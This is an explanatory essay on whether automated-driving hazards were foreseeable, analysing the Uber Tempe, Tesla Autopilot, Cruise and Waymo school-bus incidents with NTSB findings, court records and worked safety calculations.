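These arguments strongly support the weak form of the claim about situations, that any list made in advance will be incomplete. They don't show that a system must fail in every situation missing from the list. The rules of addition give the right answer even for sums that nobody has written down. Similarly, a driver who has never seen a mirror ball in the road can apply the rule that cars shouldn't hit solid objects. In the terms of ISO 21448, a good general rule makes some unknown hazardous scenarios safe without anyone discovering them.

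Human drivers show that general rules can cover many unlisted cases. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, though learners have already spent years watching how people and objects move. Koopman describes how drivers who meet something completely new usually cope, either because they understand enough about how the world works to make a sensible guess or because they sense that something is wrong and reduce the risk while they think. People also crash in unfamiliar situations, so these rules do not cover every case.

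The qualification problem also applies to the rules, because they have exceptions. A car that brakes hard for anything in its lane will brake for a plastic bag on a motorway, and a car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop on a railway crossing. The rules still help engineers a good deal, because a few rules probably have far fewer exceptions than there are things that can appear on a road.

To drive by general rules, an AI system has to detect things it has no name for, infer what they mean for its driving, and choose an action that will be reasonably safe even if that inference is wrong. An image classifier that can only choose among known classes has to label a kangaroo as a pedestrian or a dog, or miss it. *Open-set recognition* lets the classifier label an object as belonging to none of the known classes. McCarthy's program needed a similar general category, "something wrong with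 the boat". AlShami and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, Fishyscapes, which showed that finding unexpected objects was far from solved even on ordinary city streets.

A newer benchmark, COOOL, contains more than 200 dashcam videos, with hazards that include kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. Annotators labelled the objects in every frame and recorded how the driver reacted. The benchmark tests whether a program can detect unknown hazards and predict which of them will become dangerous. The drivers' reactions help show which objects new to the program warrant hard braking, such as a wild boar, and which do not, such as a plastic bag.

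AlShami and colleagues see promise in models trained on pictures and text from the internet. Such a model may recognise a kangaroo even if no kangaroo appears in any driving data, so what counts as unfamiliar depends on the system. Liu and Feng also think these models could help with rare events but caution that the models sometimes hallucinate.

A published benchmark can't fully test a system for an open world, because developers can train on the hazards it includes. If it includes kangaroos, for example, developers can train the system on kangaroos, and a high score would then be weak evidence that the system can handle ostriches. Testers would get better evidence by using hazards they had kept secret until the day of the test.

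Familiar objects in unfamiliar situations may be harder to handle than unfamiliar objects. Koopman reports that his team found that an early vision system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. A person in a yellow raincoat is still a familiar kind of object. Koopman adds that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in cases their training didn't cover, so a car may not detect that it needs help. In the example of the construction worker's stop sign, a detector of unfamiliar objects would flag nothing, because the person, the pole and the sign are all familiar. The car would have to detect that the worker is holding the pole up and interpret this as a signal to wait.

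## Crashes whose hazards were foreseeable: Uber in Tempe and Tesla Autopilot

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was fitted with Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Any designer would expect a car to encounter people and bicycles.

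The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from data the car recorded.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with radar, cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following its lane, and from the positions it had recorded for the object so far. These are the main entries in the log:

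| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
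| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, so it predicted they would stay where they were. As the woman walked across the road towards the car's lane, the software alternated between predicting that she would stand still and that she would travel up the next lane in the same direction as the car, neither of which put her in the car's way.

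By 1.5 seconds before impact she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. Three-tenths of a second later there was no longer room to do that, and the software registered an emergency. (The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a right turn.)

Uber had programmed the car to withhold braking for one second after detecting an emergency. This *action suppression* gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the operator time to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the operator when it began. After that second, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

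### Room to stop

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes with a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Uber's car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, and Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². That gives

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.7^2}{2\times 7}\approx 28\ \text{metres}$$

The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. This gradual build-up raises the stopping distance to about 41 metres.

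The car was 350 feet (107 metres) from the woman when its radar first detected her, and gentle braking, at about 1.8 m/s², would have stopped it in time. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped. When the software registered the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres were left.

Even without the one-second delay, the car could not have stopped in time within Uber's braking limits. If it had begun braking at 1.2 seconds, the braking force would have built up so slowly that the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph when it reached her. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², it would have reached her at about 17 mph, and she would have had slightly longer to get out of the way. Most of the opportunity to prevent the crash had gone by then, because the software had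 spent more than four seconds predicting the wrong path.

Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because false alarms could make the car brake violently for nothing. The worry was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The rule against braking hard when a crash was unavoidable is harder to defend. Under that rule, a car that detected a hazard too late to stop braked less than one that detected it in time, although braking could still have made the impact less severe.

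The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its system switched on, varying the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the situation on a test track with a dummy and a bicycle. A standard car of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

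### Whether the software could recognise jaywalkers

The NTSB's report explains that Uber's software could detect and identify pedestrians, but could not assign a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It might still predict that such a person would cross, from their speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. In Tempe it never classified the woman as one. A common account of the crash, that the software could not recognise jaywalkers, is therefore imprecise, though it is close to the NTSB's own statement that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

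The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier and shorter document from the same investigation, has almost the same sentence about jaywalkers and the same exception for someone continually detected as a pedestrian. The final report therefore didn't introduce this as a correction, though people sometimes treat it as one. The final report differs mainly in giving more weight to the discarded positions when explaining why the prediction failed.

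The software kept changing its label for the woman, discarded her earlier positions each time it did, and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at that spot. The designers had not accounted for people crossing there. They had anticipated both people and bicycles, but not that the software would keep changing its label when it encountered a person with a bicycle. The Tempe crash therefore involved both sources of surprise from the delivery robot example, and each made the other worse. The software might have compensated for the missing goal if it had kept the label "pedestrian", and for the changing labels if it had kept a record of her positions.

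Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It then ran the new version on the data from the crash and reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes, so the test can't show which change would have prevented the crash.

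### What Uber knew beforehand

The Uber car was operating within the conditions it was built for, so straying outside them does not explain why the company missed the hazard. Uber's limits for Tempe (in effect, the system's operational design domain) allowed speeds of up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads other than highways, day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The car was on a mapped route, within the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

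People also crossed there. The road's wide, landscaped median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although four signs told pedestrians not to cross. The city counted 66 pedestrians on about 500 feet of the road one day that June, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

Uber had identified the hazard of jaywalkers and prepared its human operators for it, but had not given the software the corresponding goal. Its training course for operators included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers on a closed track. Several operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Accident records would have given little warning. They showed no pedestrian deaths or injuries on that stretch of road in ten years, and none of the 37 earlier incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian.

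The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of the system's limitations. It accepted that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system and that errors were a normal part of development, so the risk was foreseeable. It criticized Uber because the company needed several independent safeguards for the times when the software was wrong, but had removed or weakened some of those it had.

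Even so, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the *probable cause*, its term for the main finding. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures to keep them alert as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

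### Automation complacency

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

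Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away an ordinary driver would have seen the woman. Even so, darkness is a poor explanation for the crash.

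The NTSB treated the distraction as a typical result of *automation complacency*, the decline in performance when people don't monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. It tends to be worse when the system rarely fails, so improving the automation can make the person supervising it less reliable.

The operator had completed the 11.2-mile route 73 times since her training, or about 820 miles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software made a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles on average. She would then have had about a 92% chance of seeing none in 820 miles, so most operators with her experience would have learned that nothing happens when they look away. A company with dozens of cars on the road would see such mistakes regularly, so it would have much better information about the danger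 than any one operator.

Uber had some of that information. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed videos from the cameras facing its operators and found 18 who had broken the rule against using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. But supervisors usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

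When she began her training in 2017, each car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber equipped the cars with a tablet that made note-taking easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. The NTSB regarded the second person as an extra safeguard, both as someone who might notice a hazard and as a reminder to the driver to pay attention.

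If two people each independently looked away 34% of the time, both would be looking away about 12% of the time. The real benefit of a second person could be smaller, because that person also had a laptop to look at, or larger, because few people would watch television at work beside a colleague. After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited its test cars to 25 mph.

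### Autopilot and the crossing trucks

Uber could train, film and dismiss its operators. A company that sells a driver-assistance system to the public has much less control over the people who supervise the system. One such system is Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB's 2017 report, he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The truck driver had failed to give way. Autopilot did not respond to the truck because Tesla had not designed it to recognise vehicles crossing from the side.

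Tesla's manual described the steering function as suitable for limited-access highways, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, but the car let the driver use Autopilot there. The NTSB warned that misuse would remain a risk if such systems could be used outside the conditions they were designed for, and it recommended that manufacturers build in limits to prevent this. It separately asked six manufacturers for better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention and to alert them when they aren't, a recommendation it repeats in its Tempe report.

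On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 drove under the trailer of another truck crossing a divided highway, and the Tesla's driver died. He had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds earlier. The car was travelling at 69 mph, and neither he nor Autopilot braked or steered away. In its 2020 report on the crash, the NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also found that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for had contributed to the crash. Tesla had told investigators that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

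That position has some logic, since a driver can see a junction ahead and switch Autopilot off. But it relies on the driver's attention, which automation complacency weakens. Ten seconds is too short for boredom to set in, so the Delray Beach driver had probably learned to rely on Autopilot on earlier trips.

The Williston and Delray Beach crashes are also much stronger evidence of foreseeability together than separately. Before Williston, Tesla might have argued that a truck was unlikely to cross just when a driver had stopped watching. The 2017 report identified that combination as a hazard and recommended a remedy. Nobody could have predicted that it would happen again in Delray Beach or in March 2019, but engineers didn't need to know the place or date to act on the recommendation.

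A limit on where a system may operate has to exclude the hazard and be enforced. Uber's limit was enforced, because the software would start only on a mapped route, but the Tempe crash happened on such a route. Autopilot's manual described a suitable kind of road, but drivers could still use the system on other kinds, which is where the Florida crashes happened.

### Benavides v. Tesla and foreseeable misuse

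On 25 April 2019, eight weeks after the Delray Beach crash, a Tesla on Autopilot caused a death that led to a jury trial. George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

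McGee settled separately with the victims' side, while Tesla went to trial and blamed him. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the company compared the crash to "so many unfortunate accidents since cellphones were invented". Tesla was defending itself, but it also conceded that drivers who look for their phones are a well-known hazard.

*Foreseeable misuse* is a legal term for using a product in a way its maker didn't intend but could reasonably expect. For example, people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a manufacturer should consider whether its chair will hold someone standing on it. The manufacturer doesn't have to know who will stand on the chair, or when. Legal foreseeability requires much less than action prediction because it concerns a kind of event. The manufacturer doesn't need to know accurately how often the misuse will happen either, as long as it is common enough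 that a reasonable maker would have considered it.

Whether a maker is liable for the misuse is a separate question. In Florida, a plaintiff can prove that a design is defective by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect (the *consumer-expectations test*) or that its risks outweighed its benefits (the *risk-utility test*), according to a defence-side article by the law firm WSHB. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom decided that a jury should hear the case under both tests. A reasonable jury could find that consumers don't expect a system to switch on in conditions it wasn't designed for, and that Tesla had a practical alternative, such as stricter limits on where Autopilot would work, that might have reduced foreseeable misuse.

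McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but the judge held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible. Stempel (2025) reports that she gave particular weight to his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers of the risks, partly because drivers might have trouble finding them in a manual displayed on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of a manufacturing defect and of negligent misrepresentation. The remaining claims concerned the design and the warnings, and did not require proof that this particular car was faulty.

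In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down the award as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon and Angulo had never agreed to rely on Autopilot, and the woman in Tempe had not agreed to take part in Uber's tests.

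Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, and other organisations support the appeal, arguing that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was again blaming the driver's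 recklessness and denying any defect.

These objections concern who should pay and how much a maker has to do about misuse, so a win for Tesla would not show that distracted driving was hard to foresee. The verdict doesn't prove that engineers could have foreseen it either, because jurors knew the crash had happened and also had to consider the warnings and what ordinary consumers expect. The NTSB's Williston report is better evidence of foreseeability, because investigators published it about a year and a half before McGee dropped his phone.

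### How much anyone could have predicted

A fair test of foreseeability is whether the information people had before a crash, taken alone, pointed to this hazard more clearly than to hundreds of others. The comparison matters because almost any hazard can look obvious after a crash, and someone searching old training materials and memos will usually find a sentence that seems to predict what happened. The Tempe crash meets this test fairly easily, because Uber ran a training exercise on jaywalkers and had caught 18 operators using their phones. Before the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB had already described the combination of a crossing truck, an inattentive driver and a system used on the wrong kind of road.

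Probably nobody could have predicted that Uber's software would label one woman a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again and later a bicycle, at the exact moments it did. That is a failure of action prediction, and it supports the weak form of the claim that people can't fully predict such systems. But Uber's engineers could have planned for labels to change without knowing when they would. They had written a rule that discarded an object's history when its label changed. Anyone who asked how that rule would affect a person who was hard to classify could have worked out the danger in advance.

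It may also have been hard to see how the separate decisions would combine. Suppressing false alarms, switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and reducing the crew to one person each had a practical reason, and each left the operator as the main remaining safeguard. An engineer reviewing any one of them alone could have found it acceptable as long as the operator was watching. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. The NTSB notes that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, but doesn't specify which. So some of those involved may have known about particular weaknesses without anyone considering them all together.

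These cases can't show what proportion of automated-vehicle crashes have foreseeable causes. The NTSB investigates only a small number of crashes, and those with a distracted human in the driver's seat tend to have a familiar explanation. Hazards that companies foresaw and dealt with don't cause crashes, so they never reach investigators. A different sample might include more crashes that nobody had foreseen. Driverless cars, such as those of Cruise and Waymo, are a more direct test of the software because no one in the driver's seat is supposed to catch its mistakes.

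## Driverless failures after extensive testing: Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane, and then fled. The taxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath it. California had allowed Cruise to run its cars without safety drivers and to charge for rides. Nobody was in the taxi or continuously supervising it remotely, so software alone controlled it.

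Cruise commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines their findings into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, because the company wanted to regain public trust.

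### A pedestrian thrown into the lane

After the light turned green for the taxi and a Nissan beside it, the woman began crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
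| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the taxi's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The taxi's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | The taxi starts to pull over |
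| 8.8 | 0 | The taxi stops for good |

Cruise employees used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision, and the chief executive called the event an extremely rare "edge case". The taxi needed no special plan for thrown pedestrians, because it only had to brake when a person suddenly entered its lane, which every designer of a self-driving car expects to happen. This holds even though Cruise may well have been right that nobody would have listed this exact sequence in advance. Koopman points out that the woman could also have entered the taxi's path by noticing the Nissan and running back towards the pavement.

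The taxi still had room to stop when she entered its lane. Its speed was 8.2 metres per second and she was 6.6 metres away, so the formula used for the Tempe crash gives the constant deceleration it needed:

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{8.2^2}{2\times 6.6}\approx 5.1\ \text{m/s}^2$$

If the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond, the required deceleration would rise to about 6.8 m/s², which an ordinary car can still manage on a dry road. Exponent also concluded that immediate braking would have avoided the collision, but the software sent the braking command about half a second too late.

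Few human drivers could have reacted within that half-second, but a human driver would have had an earlier warning. When the Nissan hit the woman, in view of the taxi's camera, the taxi was still roughly 23 metres from where it later hit her. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 5 m/s² would have stopped in about 18 metres. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or steered away.

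Even earlier, 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it did not consider that two other road users might collide with each other. As in Nolte and colleagues' example of a pedestrian hidden between parked cars, the designers' specification had a gap. They could have noticed it by asking what happens to the taxi when other people crash nearby.

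The taxi also more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to deal with anything unexpected. Koopman argues that accelerating towards her conflicted with a California law that requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks.

One general rule did work, and it applied however the woman had got into the road. The software had largely lost track of her as a pedestrian, but it detected something in the road ahead and braked in case it was a person.

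### Why the taxi moved again

The taxi started moving one-twentieth of a second after it had stopped. The software diagnosed the collision using its tracking of nearby objects just before the impact. By then the woman was so close that the taxi's own body hid much of her from its lidar. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over. An error involving its map also contributed to the decision to move.

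Pulling over was a *fallback*, something a system does when it can't continue normally. Engineers call the result a *minimal risk condition*. The name is misleading, because the standard that defines it requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not classify or track them. Her body held the taxi back enough to make its left front wheel spin. The software treated the spinning as a fault in the taxi's movement and gradually stopped the taxi. Without that check, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

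The dragging was easier to foresee than the first collision, because a pedestrian hit by a car may end up under it, however they came to be in its path. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not have driven on without investigating. It found no hardware or software fault, so the danger came from the design. ISO 21448 covers dangers of this kind.

A simple comparison shows when pulling over makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that someone is trapped, *H* the harm from moving if so, and *W* the harm from waiting while a remote worker looks at the cameras. The car should move only if

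$$pH<W$$

Remote workers connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the woman. Waiting for them would have briefly blocked a lane and created a small risk that someone would run into the back of the taxi. Even if *p* had been only one in a thousand, waiting would almost certainly have been better. A driver with a flat tyre and nobody nearby can reasonably move the car without waiting, because *p* is close to zero.

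The software could apply this reasoning only if it could detect when *p* might be high. Its fallback depended on the same model of the surroundings that had just proved unreliable. A safer rule would have kept the taxi still after any collision with an unidentified object until a person had checked, however the software classified the impact.

Koopman suggests that Cruise might have designed the taxi to move so quickly because critics had attacked the company over cars that often blocked traffic and emergency vehicles in San Francisco. A human safety driver could have noticed the impact and kept the taxi still. Koopman argues that Cruise removed these drivers too early, given the earlier incidents.

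Remote workers saw and heard the collision, but Cruise first classified it as minor. The company kept its fleet running and did not mention the dragging in its early reports to federal regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November, after taking its driverless cars off California's roads.

### A power outage and a whole fleet

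A stopped car can also do harm, especially if many stop at once. Waymo's robotaxis shut down during a San Francisco power outage, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* dates this to December 2025 and reports that cars stalled at traffic lights that had lost power. According to the article, they held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and at least 63 cars needed manual retrieval. These figures are uncertain because HeadTopics is a news aggregator and its description of a later Waymo incident differs from the federal investigators' account.

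Power cuts in large cities are foreseeable. Drivers in California learn to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, and engineers can test whether a car does the same. But a test with one car won't show what happens when hundreds need help at the same time.

In a hypothetical fleet, 300 cars share ten remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, each car asks one question an hour, or five a minute across the fleet, which the workers easily handle. During a power cut, each moving car asks one every five minutes. That is 60 questions a minute at first, so a queue forms and grows until about 200 cars are stopped in the road waiting for answers, blocking the city even though each car is following a cautious rule.

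A power cut gives many cars the same problem at once, and cars with the same software are likely to respond in the same way. If cars broke down for unrelated reasons, many would rarely fail at once, and a company could estimate the usual number of breakdowns and employ enough people to deal with them.

Every common fallback depends on some condition outside the car:

| Fallback | A case where it usually helps | A case where it can do harm |
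|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | An obstacle on a quiet street | A railway crossing, or a street that a fire engine needs |
| Pull over | A flat tyre | A person under the car |
| Ask a remote worker | One confused car with time to wait | A citywide power cut |
| Slow down and continue | Loose gravel | Deep water |

### How an update exposed a conflict around school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait, often including those coming the other way. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past buses while the signals were still on.

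NHTSA opened a federal investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 17 October after a media report. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by that July, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo later said that much of the trouble began with software released on 20 August, so those miles had not tested that version. A crash rate measured on one version is good evidence about the next only if the changes between them don't affect crash risk.

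According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars not to obstruct *priority vehicles*, including public buses and school buses. This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem, until the August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could now classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then move out of the way, even though the school bus's lights were still flashing.

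A simplified version of the software shows how this can happen. One rule makes the car wait for a school bus, and another makes it move if it is blocking a priority vehicle. As long as the prediction component treats a loading bus as stationary, only the waiting rule applies. If an update makes the component predict that the bus is about to pull out, both rules apply, and the car leaves if the designers ranked the moving rule higher.

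Each part can pass its own tests. The rule for clearing the way correctly makes room for a bus that is trying to leave, and the new predictions may be more accurate on average than the old ones. The fault lies in how the software ranks the rules, which has no effect until both apply at once. Waymo's remedy supports this interpretation, because it stopped the software from ranking clearing the way above waiting for the bus.

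Checking every interaction between components takes much more work than checking every component. A system with 50 components has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each combination can behave differently in different traffic. Waymo's engineers may therefore have had no idea that this update would affect this feature, and they probably didn't know there was a mechanism to look for until they found it in October.

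The hazard was foreseeable, because every company operating in an American city knows about school buses and Waymo's software already had special provisions for them. A tester would not have needed to know anything about the two components to check whether cars stayed still until a bus's lights stopped flashing.

Such a test would have needed many repetitions. If the conflict appeared in only 1% of encounters, a car would pass 20 independent trials without an error about 82% of the time. Testers would need 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Waymo's account does not give the actual failure rate, so it does not show how easily a test before release could have found the problem.

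Waymo found its first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction ahead of its usual schedule, and it installed the correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December, it decided on a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

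The August update may not explain every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May, a count that starts before the update was released. In the case that prompted the federal investigation, NHTSA describes a car that came from a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. That doesn't closely resemble waiting for a bus and then trying to get out of its way. If any of the Atlanta cases happened before August, the same mistake must have had at least one other cause in the software.

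### After the school-bus repair

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and wanted Waymo to stop operating there during school travel times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA on 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped and whether it had a suitable fix. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend the service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

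Waymo also brought two cars to a parking lot for a four-hour test with seven school buses from different manufacturers. The school official who provided the buses said two or three more violations followed. A parking lot lets engineers examine how a car detects lights and stop arms, but it may leave out the traffic that affects what the car does next. By January 2026 the Austin count had reached 23, and Education Week (2026) quotes a district spokesperson saying that violations had continued after the recall.

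One of these incidents had a different cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

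The car responded correctly at first, and its software detected that it needed help. The worker who was supposed to correct its mistakes then gave it the wrong answer. Changing the priority of two rules in the software would not prevent such an error. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker made it.

A company can reduce this risk by deciding how much weight an answer should have. Imagine a car whose cameras indicate a 95% chance that the signals are active, and a remote worker who is right 98% of the time. If the worker answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

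$$\frac{0.95\times0.02}{0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.98}\approx 28\%$$

This calculation assumes that the car and the worker make errors independently. A 28% chance of passing children as they board is far too high, so the car should ask someone else or keep waiting. The real car's confidence is not public, but when a car asks a worker about a known danger, one person's answer shouldn't automatically cancel a safe stop.

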